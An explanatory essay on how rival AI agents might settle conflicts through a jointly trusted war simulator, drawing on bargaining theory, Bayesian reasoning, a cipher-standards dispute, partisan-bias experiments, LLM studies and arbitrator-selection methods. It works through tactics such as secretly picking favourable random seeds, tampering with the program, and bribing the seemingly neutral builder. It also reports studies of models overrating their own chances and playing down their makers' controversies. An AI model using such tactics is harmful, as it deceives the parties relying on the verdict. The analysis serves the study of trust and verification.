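# How rival AI agents could choose and trust a neutral simulator

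## Settling a conflict by simulation, and why the choice of simulator matters

Settlement by simulation is a proposed way for two AI agents in conflict to divide the stakes without going to war. They give a description of both sides to a program, the simulator, which estimates side A's chance of winning a war. Side A takes that share of the stakes, side B takes the rest, and both avoid the destruction a war would have caused. The idea builds on the bargaining theory of war, which political scientists and economists developed to explain why states fight. There is no record of two AI agents settling a dispute this way, so the case for it rests on theory and, to a lesser extent, on the history of wars between states.

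### Why rivals fight when a deal would serve both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats war as a costly lottery in which one side wins everything and neither recovers the cost of fighting. Suppose the stakes are worth 100, A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both sides do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest. The width of this bargaining range, 20, is the sum of the two costs. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs, as fractions of the stakes, are *c*A and *c*B, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. In the example, an honest verdict would give A 60, which is the middle of the range and leaves each side 10 better off than war.

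The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. It also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the stakes. Fearon thinks the last condition is easier to meet than it looks, since rivals can add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

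One reason the sides might still fight is that they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. A now wants at least 65 and B will concede at most 60, so no deal satisfies both. With these costs, the range of possible deals vanishes once A's estimate of its chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than 20 points. Something like this happened in 1904. Russian leaders thought it almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more about its own reformed, little-tested army. The Russians expected Japan to settle for less and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria, and war followed.

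The two sides' estimates can differ for several reasons. National feeling may inflate a side's opinion of itself. Competent analysts may reach different answers from the same facts because war is complicated. Or each side may know things about its own forces that the other does not. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational cause, because he follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that perfectly rational agents with the same information must arrive at the same probability. If the sides pooled what they knew, they would find the range of settlements that both prefer to war. They hold back partly because looking stronger gets a side a better deal, so each has a reason to exaggerate and the other has a reason to doubt its claims. They also hold back because a war plan is much less useful once the enemy has read it.

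In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) survey the theory that followed. If both sides know the balance of power, an impartial mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength and both will accept it. If military capabilities are secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will accept only a large share, and a weak side would pretend to be strong to get one unless asking for more carried some risk of war.

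A simulator does not solve this problem, because it will process a false description just as it would a true one. If both descriptions are truthful, Harsanyi's ideal agents need no simulator, because each would work out the same odds alone. Real agents, however, have limited computing power and their own habits of weighing evidence. Goldstein makes this point about humans and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, noting that they may analyse the same data with quite different tools. Two AI systems with different training could well differ in the same way. They would still disagree about how to get from the facts to the odds, and a simulator that both sides trust could settle that disagreement.

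### The proposal to simulate the war

In a forum discussion under a June 2017 follow-up to *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a technical post about when a program can safely accept a successor, one participant suggested that AI agents could settle a conflict by simulation. Two AIs about to go to war could agree on a procedure that predicts the result and bind themselves beforehand to accept it. The procedure could be a simulated war, or a real war in 1% of the universe. *Values handshakes*, a forum reference entry on a related form of trade between superintelligences, uses an example from the writer Scott Alexander in which an AI that wants only paperclips meets one that wants only thumbtacks. If they fight, either may be wiped out, both must use resources for weapons that they would rather use for paperclips or thumbtacks, and even the winner may be badly weakened.

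An immediate objection to the 2017 proposal was that two agents who know so little about each other that they would rather fight than bargain may also know too little to agree to exchange information. Participants in another forum discussion considered a variant in which both sides declare all their capabilities to a trusted third party, who computes each side's odds of winning. The problem is that if A expects an easy victory and is told the odds are even, it learns that B is hiding something and can look for it. One reply was that both sides should first sign an agreement with terms for every possible result, so that A learns of B's hidden capability only after it is bound by terms that account for it.

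That helps only if A is willing to sign. One commenter built a small game in which B has a secret exploit half the time, and A can remove it by spending 3 on preparations. A averages 10 by always accepting the third party's verdict and gets 15 by preparing and fighting, so A will not always accept. The problem in this game seems to be that the third party forecasts a war in which A is unprepared, although A could prepare before fighting. A verdict has to be based on the war that a side would actually fight if it refused.

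*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that standard models of crisis bargaining assume both sides already share a function that turns their true strengths into a probability of victory. If they disagree about the function, they must bargain over it, and perhaps then over how to settle that bargain, and so on. The agenda suggests deferring to a mutually trusted party who estimates the odds from public data, and raises the question of what would make both sides trust that party's judgement. A simulator is such a function written as a program, and the same question of trust applies to whoever builds it, even if the rivals build it together.

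The stakes are divided by strength, regardless of who deserves them, so that both sides have reason to keep the deal without outside enforcement. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020) deals with disputes in which no state will enforce a settlement, so an arbitrator must allow for how strong the parties would be if they went back to fighting. With a verdict of 60, A holds 60 and could expect 50 from war, while B holds 40 and could expect 30, so neither gains by breaking the deal. A single simulated war with the winner taking all would be much less stable, because A would get nothing 40% of the time and would then do better to start a real war worth 50 than to keep its word. According to Baliga and Sjöström, the proportional split enforces itself only where striking first brings no advantage. They also warn that wealth can be power, so handing over part of the stakes can change the odds that justified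 the split.

### Where bias can enter a simulator

A simulator has inputs, a model of conflict, parameters, chance events, a run and a report. Each can push the verdict away from the best honest forecast.

Even if every input is truthful, the simulator's builder still decides what to ask for. A description that lists every missile but omits hacking ability will understate the power of a side whose strength is hacking.

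The model of conflict is the set of rules that determines how a simulated war unfolds. In a very crude model, A wins each battle with probability 0.55, and whoever wins most of five battles wins the war. A then has a 59% chance of winning the war. With a single battle the chance is 55%, and with nine it is 62%, because luck is less likely to outweigh a small advantage over more battles. A builder who believes that modern wars are long can therefore shift the result several points towards the stronger side without changing any facts about either army.

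Parameters are the numbers inside the rules, such as the 0.55. In the five-battle war, raising it to 0.60 lifts the verdict from 59 to 68, so a small change that few people would think to question shifts nine points of the stakes. Such numbers are hard to estimate for AI agents. Goldstein observes that there is no obvious way to convert a multiple-choice benchmark score into a chance of victory, that a conflict might consist largely of digital attacks with little precedent, and that AI systems often behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their tests. He has a war between AI and humanity in mind, but these reasons apply at least as well when both sides are AI. He also allows that both parties might find the odds hard to estimate in the same way, and so could still agree on them. In a simulator that is itself a trained neural network, the rules and parameters are mixed together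 in the learned numbers, so nobody can pick out a single value like the 0.55.

Chance events decide who wins each simulated battle. A single simulated war yields only a winner, so the program must run many wars and count how often A wins. If A's true chance of winning is 60 percent, an estimate from a hundred wars will typically be off by about five percentage points, and one from ten thousand by about half a point. The random seed, a starting number, determines every chance event. An operator who secretly tried twenty seeds at a hundred wars each, and kept the one that suited A best, would raise A's estimated chance by about nine points on average without changing the code.

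Whoever runs the program may run a slightly different version from the one both sides approved. Whoever reports the result could simply give a false number, but even an honest reporter has to choose how to count the outcomes. Suppose A wins 50 of 100 simulated wars, B wins 20, and 30 end in stalemate. A's reported chance of winning is about 71% if the report drops the stalemates and 65% if it splits them evenly between the two sides.

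The bargaining range leaves room for some bias. In the original example, B loses eight points to the bias but still prefers a verdict of 68 to war. If B knew the true odds, it would rather fight only if the verdict were above 70. There is less room for bias when the sides would lose little by fighting. If each side would lose 2 points, a bias of three points would be enough to prevent a deal.

### A forecast that nobody can check

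People learn to trust forecasters by comparing forecasts with what happened. If both sides accept a simulator's verdict, there is no war to compare it with. Even if they fight, one war provides little evidence. Suppose the simulator gives side A a 70% chance of winning when the best forecast is 60%, and A then wins. That victory is only about 1.17 times as likely at 70% as at 60%, so it barely helps distinguish a biased simulator from an unbiased one. A weather forecaster overcomes this problem by making hundreds of forecasts. A simulator cannot build up a record in the same way, because each accepted verdict prevents the war that would have tested it. The wars that still happen are a poor sample of the simulator's work, because in each one at least one side refused the verdict, perhaps with grounds for thinking it wrong.

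The available tests of a war simulator all leave room for doubt. The builder can test the program on past wars, but none of those were between AI agents. The rivals could fight a real war over 1% of the territory, but the loser could argue that small wars do not predict large ones. The effects of new weapons are even harder to prove. One forum participant asked how anyone could have convinced a rival of the power of atomic bombs by simulation alone if nobody had ever set one off. Trust therefore has to rest mostly on how the builder made the program and how the operator ran it.

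### Error, bias and tampering

If the verdict is 66 when the best forecast is 60, B loses six points whatever caused the gap, but what B should do about it depends on the cause.

Honest error, such as that from running too few simulated wars or from a bug that scrambles some battles at random, may help either side, and neither can tell beforehand which. More runs and more careful programming reduce it, and two sides who dislike risk might accept a fair amount of it. Unintended bias favours one side though nobody meant it to, as when a builder sets the parameters from wars fought by forces much like A's. It recurs in every run, so extra runs only make the wrong number more precise. But nobody has concealed it, so someone who looks in the right place can find it.

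Someone who secretly tampers with the program can learn which tests B plans to run and make the program pass them, so a clean result is weaker evidence against tampering than against an innocent mistake. B also can't catch the tampering later by comparing the simulation with the real war, because the war never happens.

The bargaining range may not limit the damage either, because B turned to a simulator for lack of a firm estimate of its own. If B had a firm estimate of 60, it would refuse any verdict above 70, so a false verdict could take at most ten points from it. Without one, if B believes a false verdict of 85, it will conclude that war is worth 15 − 10 = 5 to it and hand over 85, since keeping 15 seems better than fighting. B can guard against this by doubting the simulator, but if it doubts enough, it will also reject honest verdicts.

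## How suspicion leads a side to reject the verdict

A side can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much it can distrust a simulator and still accept the result. By this reasoning, fairly moderate suspicion is enough to prevent a settlement. This argument is theoretical. Evidence about how suspicious parties behave comes from a dispute among states over encryption standards, an experiment with partisan television viewers, and tests of current AI models, none of which involved a forecast of war.

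### The acceptance rule

Suppose the operator reports a verdict *v*, in points out of 100, and B must either accept it or fight. Accepting leaves B with 100 − *v*. After seeing the verdict, B puts A's chance of winning at *e* percent. If the fighting itself would take *c* points from B, then B expects to end up with 100 − *e* − *c* by fighting. B therefore accepts when *v* is at most *e* + *c*. Likewise, A accepts any verdict that is no lower than its own updated estimate minus the points that fighting would take from A.

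The estimate *e* has to be the one B holds after hearing the verdict *v*, because the verdict is itself evidence. If B trusted the simulator completely, *e* would equal *v* and B would accept any number. If B gave the simulator no credence, *e* would not change, and B would accept only what it would have conceded anyway.

Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's probability of winning is 60%, and an 80% chance that it is 40%. B's estimate is then 44%, and since B would lose 10 by fighting, it would concede up to 54 without a simulator. A is sure that its probability of winning is 60% and would lose only 4 by fighting, so it holds out for 56. They can't agree, so they turn to a simulator. An honest simulator returns the true figure, 40% or 60%, while a tampered one always returns 60%. B puts the chance of tampering at 20% and has no reason to think it more likely when A is weak than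 when A is strong.

The operator reports 60. From B's point of view there are two ways this could have happened:

- A's true chance is 60%, in which case the program returns 60 whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The probability of this is 0.2.
- A's true chance is 40% and someone has tampered with the program. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The total is 0.36, so the probability that A's chance really is 60% is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 56%. B's estimate of A's chance rises only from 44 to about 51. B's suspicion also rises, from 20% to 0.2 / 0.36, or about 56%, because a tampered program was certain to return 60 and an honest one would have done so only a fifth of the time. (The two probabilities match only because B started with 20% for both.) B now thinks the simulator is more likely rigged than not, but still accepts because 60 is less than 51 + 10. Accepting gives B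 40, and it values war at about 39.

B should reject the verdict if its suspicion is above 25%. If A's true chance of winning is 60%, war is worth 30 to B, and refusing the verdict loses B 10. If A's true chance is 40%, war is worth 50 to B, and accepting the verdict loses B 10. Because these losses are equal, B should accept only if the verdict is at least as likely to be true as false. At a suspicion of 25%, the two are equally likely, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. At 30%, B fights, and if the simulator was honest, B has given up 40 for a war worth 30.

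How much suspicion a side will tolerate depends heavily on how much it would lose by fighting. If B would lose only 2 points by going to war, it would reject the verdict at any suspicion above about 3%.

### Why optimism makes the verdict harder to believe

B's limit also depends on how surprising the verdict is. Let *q* be B's initial probability that A's chance is 60%. With a fighting cost of 10, B accepts a verdict of 60 only if its suspicion is at most *q* / (1 − *q*). The table shows how this limit changes with *q*. Its last column gives the limit for a promise B makes before seeing the verdict.

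| B's probability that A's chance is 60% | Most that B concedes without a simulator | Highest suspicion at which B accepts a verdict of 60 | Highest suspicion at which B agrees beforehand to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 52 | 11% | 56% |
| 20% | 54 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 56 | 43% | 71% |
| 40% | 58 | 67% | 83% |

A wants at least 56. If B thinks there is at least a 30% chance that A is strong, it will concede that much and the sides can settle without a simulator. If B thinks the chance is lower, they can't, and a believable verdict might help them agree. But the lower B thinks the chance is, the more likely it is to attribute an honest verdict of 60 to tampering. If B gives A only a 5% chance of being strong, a suspicion of tampering just over 5% is enough to make it reject the verdict.

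### Agreeing before the verdict

B tolerates much more suspicion if it has to decide whether to be bound before the operator runs the program, because it then has to weigh both possible verdicts. If its suspicion is *s*, the program will return 60 with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s* and 40 otherwise, so the average verdict is 44 + 16*s*. Being bound is therefore worth 56 − 16*s* to B, and war is worth 56 − 10 = 46. B prefers to be bound as long as 16*s* is at most 10, so its suspicion can be as high as 62.5%.

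The difference comes from the chance that the program returns 40, which would favor B. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has tampered with the program. With probability 0.4 it returns 40. B then knows that nobody has tampered with it, and is 10 points better off than in a war. With probability 0.6 it returns 60. B then puts A's chance at about 47 and values war at a little over 43, so it loses about 3 points by keeping its word and taking 40. On average, the agreement is worth 2 points more to B than war. This supports the 2017 forum proposal's suggestion that the agents should bind themselves first.

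After signing, B will want to break the agreement whenever the verdict is 60. A deposit would help. In this example, if B lost 5 points by refusing the verdict, it would keep the agreement at every level of suspicion at which it was willing to sign, though the sides would need someone to hold the deposit. B would also prefer to see the verdict before deciding whether to sign, because it could then accept a 40 and refuse a 60, so A has good reason to insist that both sides sign first.

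Agreeing in advance to accept the verdict may also make tampering more attractive. If B's suspicion is above 25% and B is free to refuse, A gains nothing from a rigged verdict of 60, because B would reject it. Once B is bound to accept, A would gain from rigging the verdict. The 62.5% figure also holds only if B's suspicion is the same whether or not it signs, and a careful B might become more suspicious on learning that A wanted a binding agreement.

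All these limits assume that a side which rejects the verdict has to fight. If it could go back to bargaining, it would reject more often. At a suspicion of 20%, B accepts 40 because war is worth slightly less than 39 to it. Suppose B thinks a refusal has one chance in four of bringing A down to its minimum of 56, which would leave B with 44, and otherwise means war. Refusing is then worth slightly over 40, so B refuses. A deal that forbids reopening the talks might therefore hold up under more suspicion than one that allows it, even though it makes war more likely after a refusal.

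### Judging a source by what it reports

In this example, B cannot see inside the simulator and judges it only by whether the result fits B's prior beliefs. This can be rational and requires no malice from anyone. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) bases an economic model of the news on this behavior. In the model, readers do not know how good a newspaper is, and they reasonably infer that it is better when its reports agree with what they already expected.

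The same thing happens in the worked example if B worries about incompetence instead of tampering. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that the simulator is useless and returns 40 or 60 at random. B raises that estimate to 38% after a verdict of 60 and lowers it to 14% after a verdict of 40.

Newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model slant their reports towards what their readers believe, in order to look accurate. A company that supplied simulators would have a similar incentive, but its two clients would expect opposite results, and a result that improved its reputation with one would damage it with the other. The slant in the model shrinks when readers later get independent evidence of what happened, but the clients of a war simulator get no such evidence if they accept its verdict instead of fighting.

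B's doubts might not fade even if both sides could watch the simulator run for a long time. Fearon's account of war assumes that rational agents with the same information agree on the odds, and a common defence of that assumption is that shared experience eventually brings people's beliefs together. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that it may not. In the paper's model, two people with different starting beliefs watch an endless public series of signals, each either *a* or *b*, and try to work out which of two states the world is in. If they know how often each state produces an *a*, both learn the truth. But they may be slightly unsure of those frequencies, so that either state could conceivably produce any long-run share of *a*'s. In any version of the standard model, a vanishingly small amount of this doubt can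 make both people almost certain that their beliefs will end up substantially different, and each can expect to learn the truth while expecting the other not to.

Running a simulator repeatedly can show what number the program returns, but not whether that number reflects the two sides' forces or someone's interference.

Additional evidence can be less convincing if it makes people doubt its source. Acemoglu and his co-authors point out that if inspectors found nuclear residue at three sites in a country, it would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but if they found it everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, a verdict of 99 might be less likely than a verdict of 65 to convince B that A is strong.

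The theorem does not cover every kind of doubt. In one standard family of cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find that small doubts can leave large, lasting disagreements if the probability of a large departure from the expected frequency falls slowly as the departure grows, as a power of its size, but not if it falls exponentially. Tampering seems closer to the slow case, since someone who controls a program can make it return any number. But if the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs come very close for a long period before they separate again, which might be long enough to sign a settlement. An earlier version of the paper applies this kind of learning to bargaining.

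### Ciphers that states refused without finding a backdoor

A dispute over encryption shows how strongly people can distrust a product because of who built it, even when nobody has found a flaw in it. In 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. In 2014 the US delegation proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose approval helps a technology sell internationally.

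Delegates from several countries feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers Simon and Speck because it knew how to break them, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* (2017), which carried a Reuters investigation. They were thinking of Dual EC, an NSA-designed encryption component that ISO had adopted in the 2000s. In 2007, mathematicians showed that it could hide a backdoor. Documents later leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described its adoption as a success and included budget requests for inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption. ISO withdrew its approval. The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." A British delegate, Chris Mitchell, supported Simon and Speck because nobody had managed to break them, but he agreed that trust in US government participants had disappeared.

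In October 2016 a majority of the individual experts approved the ciphers, but the vote by countries fell one short of the required two-thirds. The following spring the Americans dropped the weakest versions and handed out a 22-page explanation of the design, the kind of document delegates had been seeking since 2014. The remaining versions passed the next vote of countries by a margin of one, with Japan, Germany and Israel still opposed.

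ISO's committee on security techniques rejected Simon and Speck in April 2018, three and a half years after the proposal. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, quote the working group's view that the ciphers were "not properly motivated" and that "their security properties are not sufficiently understood". They stress that the group was not judging the ciphers' quality, but lacked the confidence in them that a standard requires. The designers had said that they could not release their internal analysis. Ashur and Luykx also record a quip asking whether the backdoor was supposed to go "in the AND or the XOR", two of the elementary operations from which such ciphers are built. The design had few obvious places to hide a backdoor, but this did not reassure enough of the delegates.

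The delegates had reasons besides distrust. Ashur and Luykx end with two conclusions, "Erosion of Trust" and "Lack of Necessity". ISO had already approved other lightweight ciphers, and the widely used AES cipher was good enough for most purposes, so countries lost almost nothing by saying no. Under the acceptance rule, a B in that position should refuse on very slight suspicion. Two AI agents facing a destructive war would have reason to tolerate more suspicion. The refusal was also limited in scope, since in November 2018 ISO published separate standards for using Simon and Speck in radio identification tags, as NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* describes.

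The source of the suspicion seems to carry over to AI agents. The delegates' doubts came mainly from what the NSA had done before, and academic attempts to break the ciphers could not remove those doubts. An AI agent with a record of deception would have a similar problem if it offered to build the simulator.

### Partisans who see bias against their own side

People may be more suspicious than Bayes' rule justifies. In September 1982, after Israeli forces had moved into west Beirut, militiamen killed civilians in the city's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. Sixty-eight of the students called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly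 biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

The pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. Each group thought the journalists favoured the other side. Pro-Israeli students reported that 16% of the references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable, while pro-Arab students, who had watched the same programmes, reported 42% and 26%. Each group also expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

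The experiment could not establish whether the coverage was fair. The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view, but those who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two partisan groups. Still, at least one partisan group must have been wrong about the direction of any bias.

Vallone and colleagues identify two causes. First, partisans compared the coverage with what they took to be the truth and attributed the difference to bias, which is roughly what B does with a verdict of 60. This effect remained after the researchers allowed for differences in what the students thought the programmes contained. Those differences were the second cause, and Bayes' rule does not explain them. They are less likely with a verdict than with a news programme, because both sides can read the number 60. They are more likely when the sides inspect the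 simulator itself, because its code, assumptions and test results all need interpretation.

In both partisan groups, the students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their side. Knowledge and emotional involvement were closely correlated, so the experiment can't fully separate them, but knowledge was more strongly linked to perceived bias. A well-informed viewer can notice more facts missing from a broadcast. Likewise, an agent that knows its own forces in detail will notice more of what a simulator leaves out, and may think the omissions are deliberate.

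The effect requires strong commitment to a side. Before the main experiment, but after the 1980 presidential election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles about the election. Few of the supporters still cared about it, and they showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. The researchers suggest that the effect extends to mediators, sports referees and labour arbitrators, but did not test this.

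### Whether AI agents discount unwelcome sources

AI agents would repeat B's mistake most easily if they were too optimistic about their own side and also discounted sources that brought bad news. Almost all current tests are on large language models, the text-generating systems on which today's AI agents run. Overall, current tests give much better evidence of the optimism than of the discounting.

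Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models, and had each model privately estimate its chance of winning after every round. The average estimate was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up putting their own chance of winning above 75%. If two agents were that confident in a dispute over 100 points, A would put its chance of winning at 83% and B would put A's chance at 17%, so their estimates of what A would win by fighting would differ by 66 points. If fighting took 10 points from each side, both would accept a settlement only if those estimates differed by no more than 20 points.

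Another experiment in the same work comes closer to testing how a side responds to a verdict. The researchers had models debate copies of themselves and told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Average confidence started at 50% and rose to only 57%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. So the models largely believed an outside statement of the odds, at least when they had no reason to doubt it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and a debate is very different from a war.

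Language models show little sign of reasoning like human partisans by default. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies in which political cues had swayed people's opinions, in some cases towards their party's position. They gave ten models the same information and questions, without assigning them a political identity. None of the models' average answers correlated strongly with those of the human participants, though several models declined to answer so often that they had to be left out of some comparisons. But an agent that represents one side in a dispute has an assigned role, and Pate and colleagues cite other work in which assigned personalities produced something like motivated reasoning. A model might also have a stake without being assigned a role. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of how models discuss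 news about AI companies, reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. This is a bias in what a model tells others, and the model may still assess the bad news as true.

Models sometimes discount a statement because of who supposedly made it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements, varying only the stated author. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China". The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and about 24 on international politics. It scored one statement supporting Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was simply "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese, because it predicted that a Chinese person would hold the opposite view. *Who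 Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models change their answers much more readily in response to advice from human experts than from other AI models, even when the advice is equally uninformative. An AI agent might therefore give a verdict more or less weight depending on who appears to have produced it, regardless of the simulator's quality.

AI agents may more often be too trusting than too suspicious. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 13 models answered questions with numerical answers, were told that a named news site had given some figure, and answered again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model changed its answer was almost unrelated to the site's reliability. Newer and larger models were better at telling helpful claims from misleading ones, but no better at weighing the source. The newest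 model tested was GPT-5, which is now well behind the best.

In the experiments of *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. But this adjustment can be badly calibrated. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models, Qwen and Gemma, still moved towards a suggested answer when the prompt described the source as no better than chance, or even worse. A Bayesian would have ignored the suggestion at chance and moved away from it below chance. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also found that models were especially easy to sway with what looked like the official output of a lookup tool, and a simulator's verdict would probably reach an agent in a similar form. An agent with these weaknesses might accept a rigged verdict that B in the worked example would refuse.

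None of these experiments tests a model that represents one side in a conflict and receives an unfavourable forecast from a source it has some reason to doubt. Researchers could easily adapt the worked example to do this. They could tell an agent that it acts for B, give it the same beliefs and costs, and raise the stated chance of tampering until it refused a verdict of 60. An agent that followed Bayes' rule would start refusing just above 25%. An agent that refused at a much lower chance would be behaving like the partisan students. If an agent still accepted the verdict at 50% or 60%, a rigged simulator would be a greater risk to its owner than an unnecessary war.

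## Agreeing on who builds the simulator

Two sides that disagree about the odds of a war may still be able to agree on how to choose the simulator's builder. Employers and unions similarly have procedures for choosing an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision binds them both, that work even when they agree on nothing else. Most of the evidence about these procedures comes from labour disputes and experiments on people. Google DeepMind has also tested juries of AI agents, and three governments once jointly chose consultants to forecast the effects of a dam on the Nile.

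### Striking names and drawing lots

*An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators* (Bloom and Cavanagh, 1986) describes several ways to choose an arbitrator. In alternate striking, the two sides take turns removing a name from an odd-numbered list until one is left. In ranking with vetoes, each side privately vetoes some candidates and ranks the others, and the candidate with the best combined rank among those neither side vetoed is chosen. Other systems ignore the parties' preferences and take the next name on a rota, and a random draw would work similarly. In international arbitration, according to *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*, each party typically appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints a third as chair. The two appointees can instead choose the third themselves.

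Suppose five candidates offer to build the simulator, and the best honest forecast gives A 60. Both sides believe that the candidates' biases towards A are −6, −3, 0, +3 and +6 points, so their programs would return 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66. These biases are shared best guesses, because if the sides knew them exactly they could subtract them. A strikes the two candidates that lean towards B, B strikes the two that lean towards A, and the unbiased one is left. It doesn't matter who goes first, because A can guarantee itself at least 60 by striking −6 and −3, and B can limit A to at most 60 by striking +3 and +6.

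Now suppose that only A knows that the middle candidate favours A by 8 points, perhaps because A bribed it. Both sides strike the same names as before, and the verdict is 68. B has struck candidates that would have favoured A by 3 and 6 points, and is left with one that favours A by 8. B can't detect this from A's strikes, because A would have made the same ones without the secret knowledge. A would find it harder to use a secret ally elsewhere on the list. If the ally were the candidate thought to lean 3 points towards B, A would have to protect it by striking the apparently unbiased one, and B would wonder why. A therefore has the most to gain from corrupting the candidate with the best reputation for neutrality.

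The sides could limit the damage by drawing one of the five builders at random, or by striking one name each and drawing from the remaining three. They could also hire all five and use the median of their verdicts.

| Procedure | Verdict if the biases are as both sides believe | Verdict if the middle candidate secretly favours A by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate striking | 60 | 68 |
| Random draw from all five | 54 to 66, average 60 | 54 to 68, average 61.6 |
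| One strike each, then a random draw | 57 to 63, average 60 | 57 to 68, average 62.7 |
| Median of all five | 60 | 63 |

A random draw does best on average against a secret ally, but it often picks a builder with a bias that both sides could have avoided. This bias matters most when war would do little damage. If the damage from fighting were only 2 points for each side, four of the five candidates would return a verdict that one side would refuse, even if nobody had cheated. The median does well in both columns, and A would have to corrupt more candidates to move it much further. But the sides would have to pay five builders and describe their forces to five programs, any of which might leak this information.

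### Whether the parties rank honestly

de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied ranking with vetoes in theory and in the laboratory. With five candidates, each side vetoes two and ranks three. If both are truthful, the result has two attractive properties. No other candidate would be better for both sides, and neither side gets anyone worse than its own third choice. The trouble is that honesty is not always a side's best strategy. If everyone knows that a candidate is incompetent, each side may leave the other to veto it and save its own veto for someone else, and the incompetent candidate may then survive. The authors prove that no procedure in which both sides choose at the same time can guarantee the two properties when the sides act strategically.

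Under a proposed procedure called shortlisting, one side picks three of the five candidates and the other chooses one of those three. In the simulator example, A would shortlist 0, +3 and +6, and B would choose 0. If B drew up the list, it would offer −6, −3 and 0, and A would choose 0.

De Clippel and colleagues compared the procedures by having 158 New York University students play 40 rounds each. Seventy students used vetoes and ranks, and 88 used shortlists. Each pair had to choose one of five options, which were worth between nothing and a dollar to each player. Both players knew what every option was worth to the other.

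In the veto procedure, half of the players' choices were truthful when their interests were directly opposed. When their interests partly overlapped, the share was between 26% and 43%. With directly opposed interests, 27% of veto rounds and 18% of shortlisting rounds ended with something other than the middle option. Practice seemed to help a good deal, since the veto figure was 41% in groups that played this case at the start of the session and 11% in groups that played it at the end. In one of the cases with overlapping interests, 21% of veto rounds and 10% of shortlisting rounds had a bad outcome, and experience did not help.

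Rivals choosing a builder have directly opposed interests over bias, so the choice between these procedures may not matter very much to them. It matters more if the candidates also differ in skill, because both sides lose from a builder whose errors are large and random. None of the procedures deals with A's secret ally, because B would willingly pick that ally from a shortlist. The theory assumes that each side knows the other's preferences, which its authors think reasonable for unions and managements that deal with each other for years and receive the same information about every arbitrator.

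Evidence from real disputes is mixed. Bloom and Cavanagh studied how arbitrators were chosen in New Jersey for contract disputes between local governments and their police and firefighters. A state commission sent both parties the same list of seven arbitrators, and each party had to veto three and rank the other four. The study covered 193 lists from contract talks in 1980, and both parties had followed the instructions in full on 75 of them. The union and the employer ranked the same person first on 21 of those 75, about twice as many as chance would produce. Both preferred experienced arbitrators, and each marked down those who had tended to rule for the other side, although this effect was small.

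The researchers checked for strategic ranking by estimating the parties' preferences separately from the full rankings, the first choices alone, and the vetoes alone. If parties had been honest about their favourites but not about the rest, these estimates would have differed. They were very similar, so the researchers concluded that the parties were mostly honest.

de Clippel and colleagues doubt this test, because a strategic party might not even rank its favourite first if it expected the other side to veto that person. In later New Jersey records they found 249 cases in which an employer had ranked the same two arbitrators on two occasions and neither had been picked in the meantime. About a third of the time, the employer reversed the order. That could be strategy, but it could also be indifference, since Bloom and Cavanagh had found that the parties did not care much about the differences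 between many of the arbitrators.

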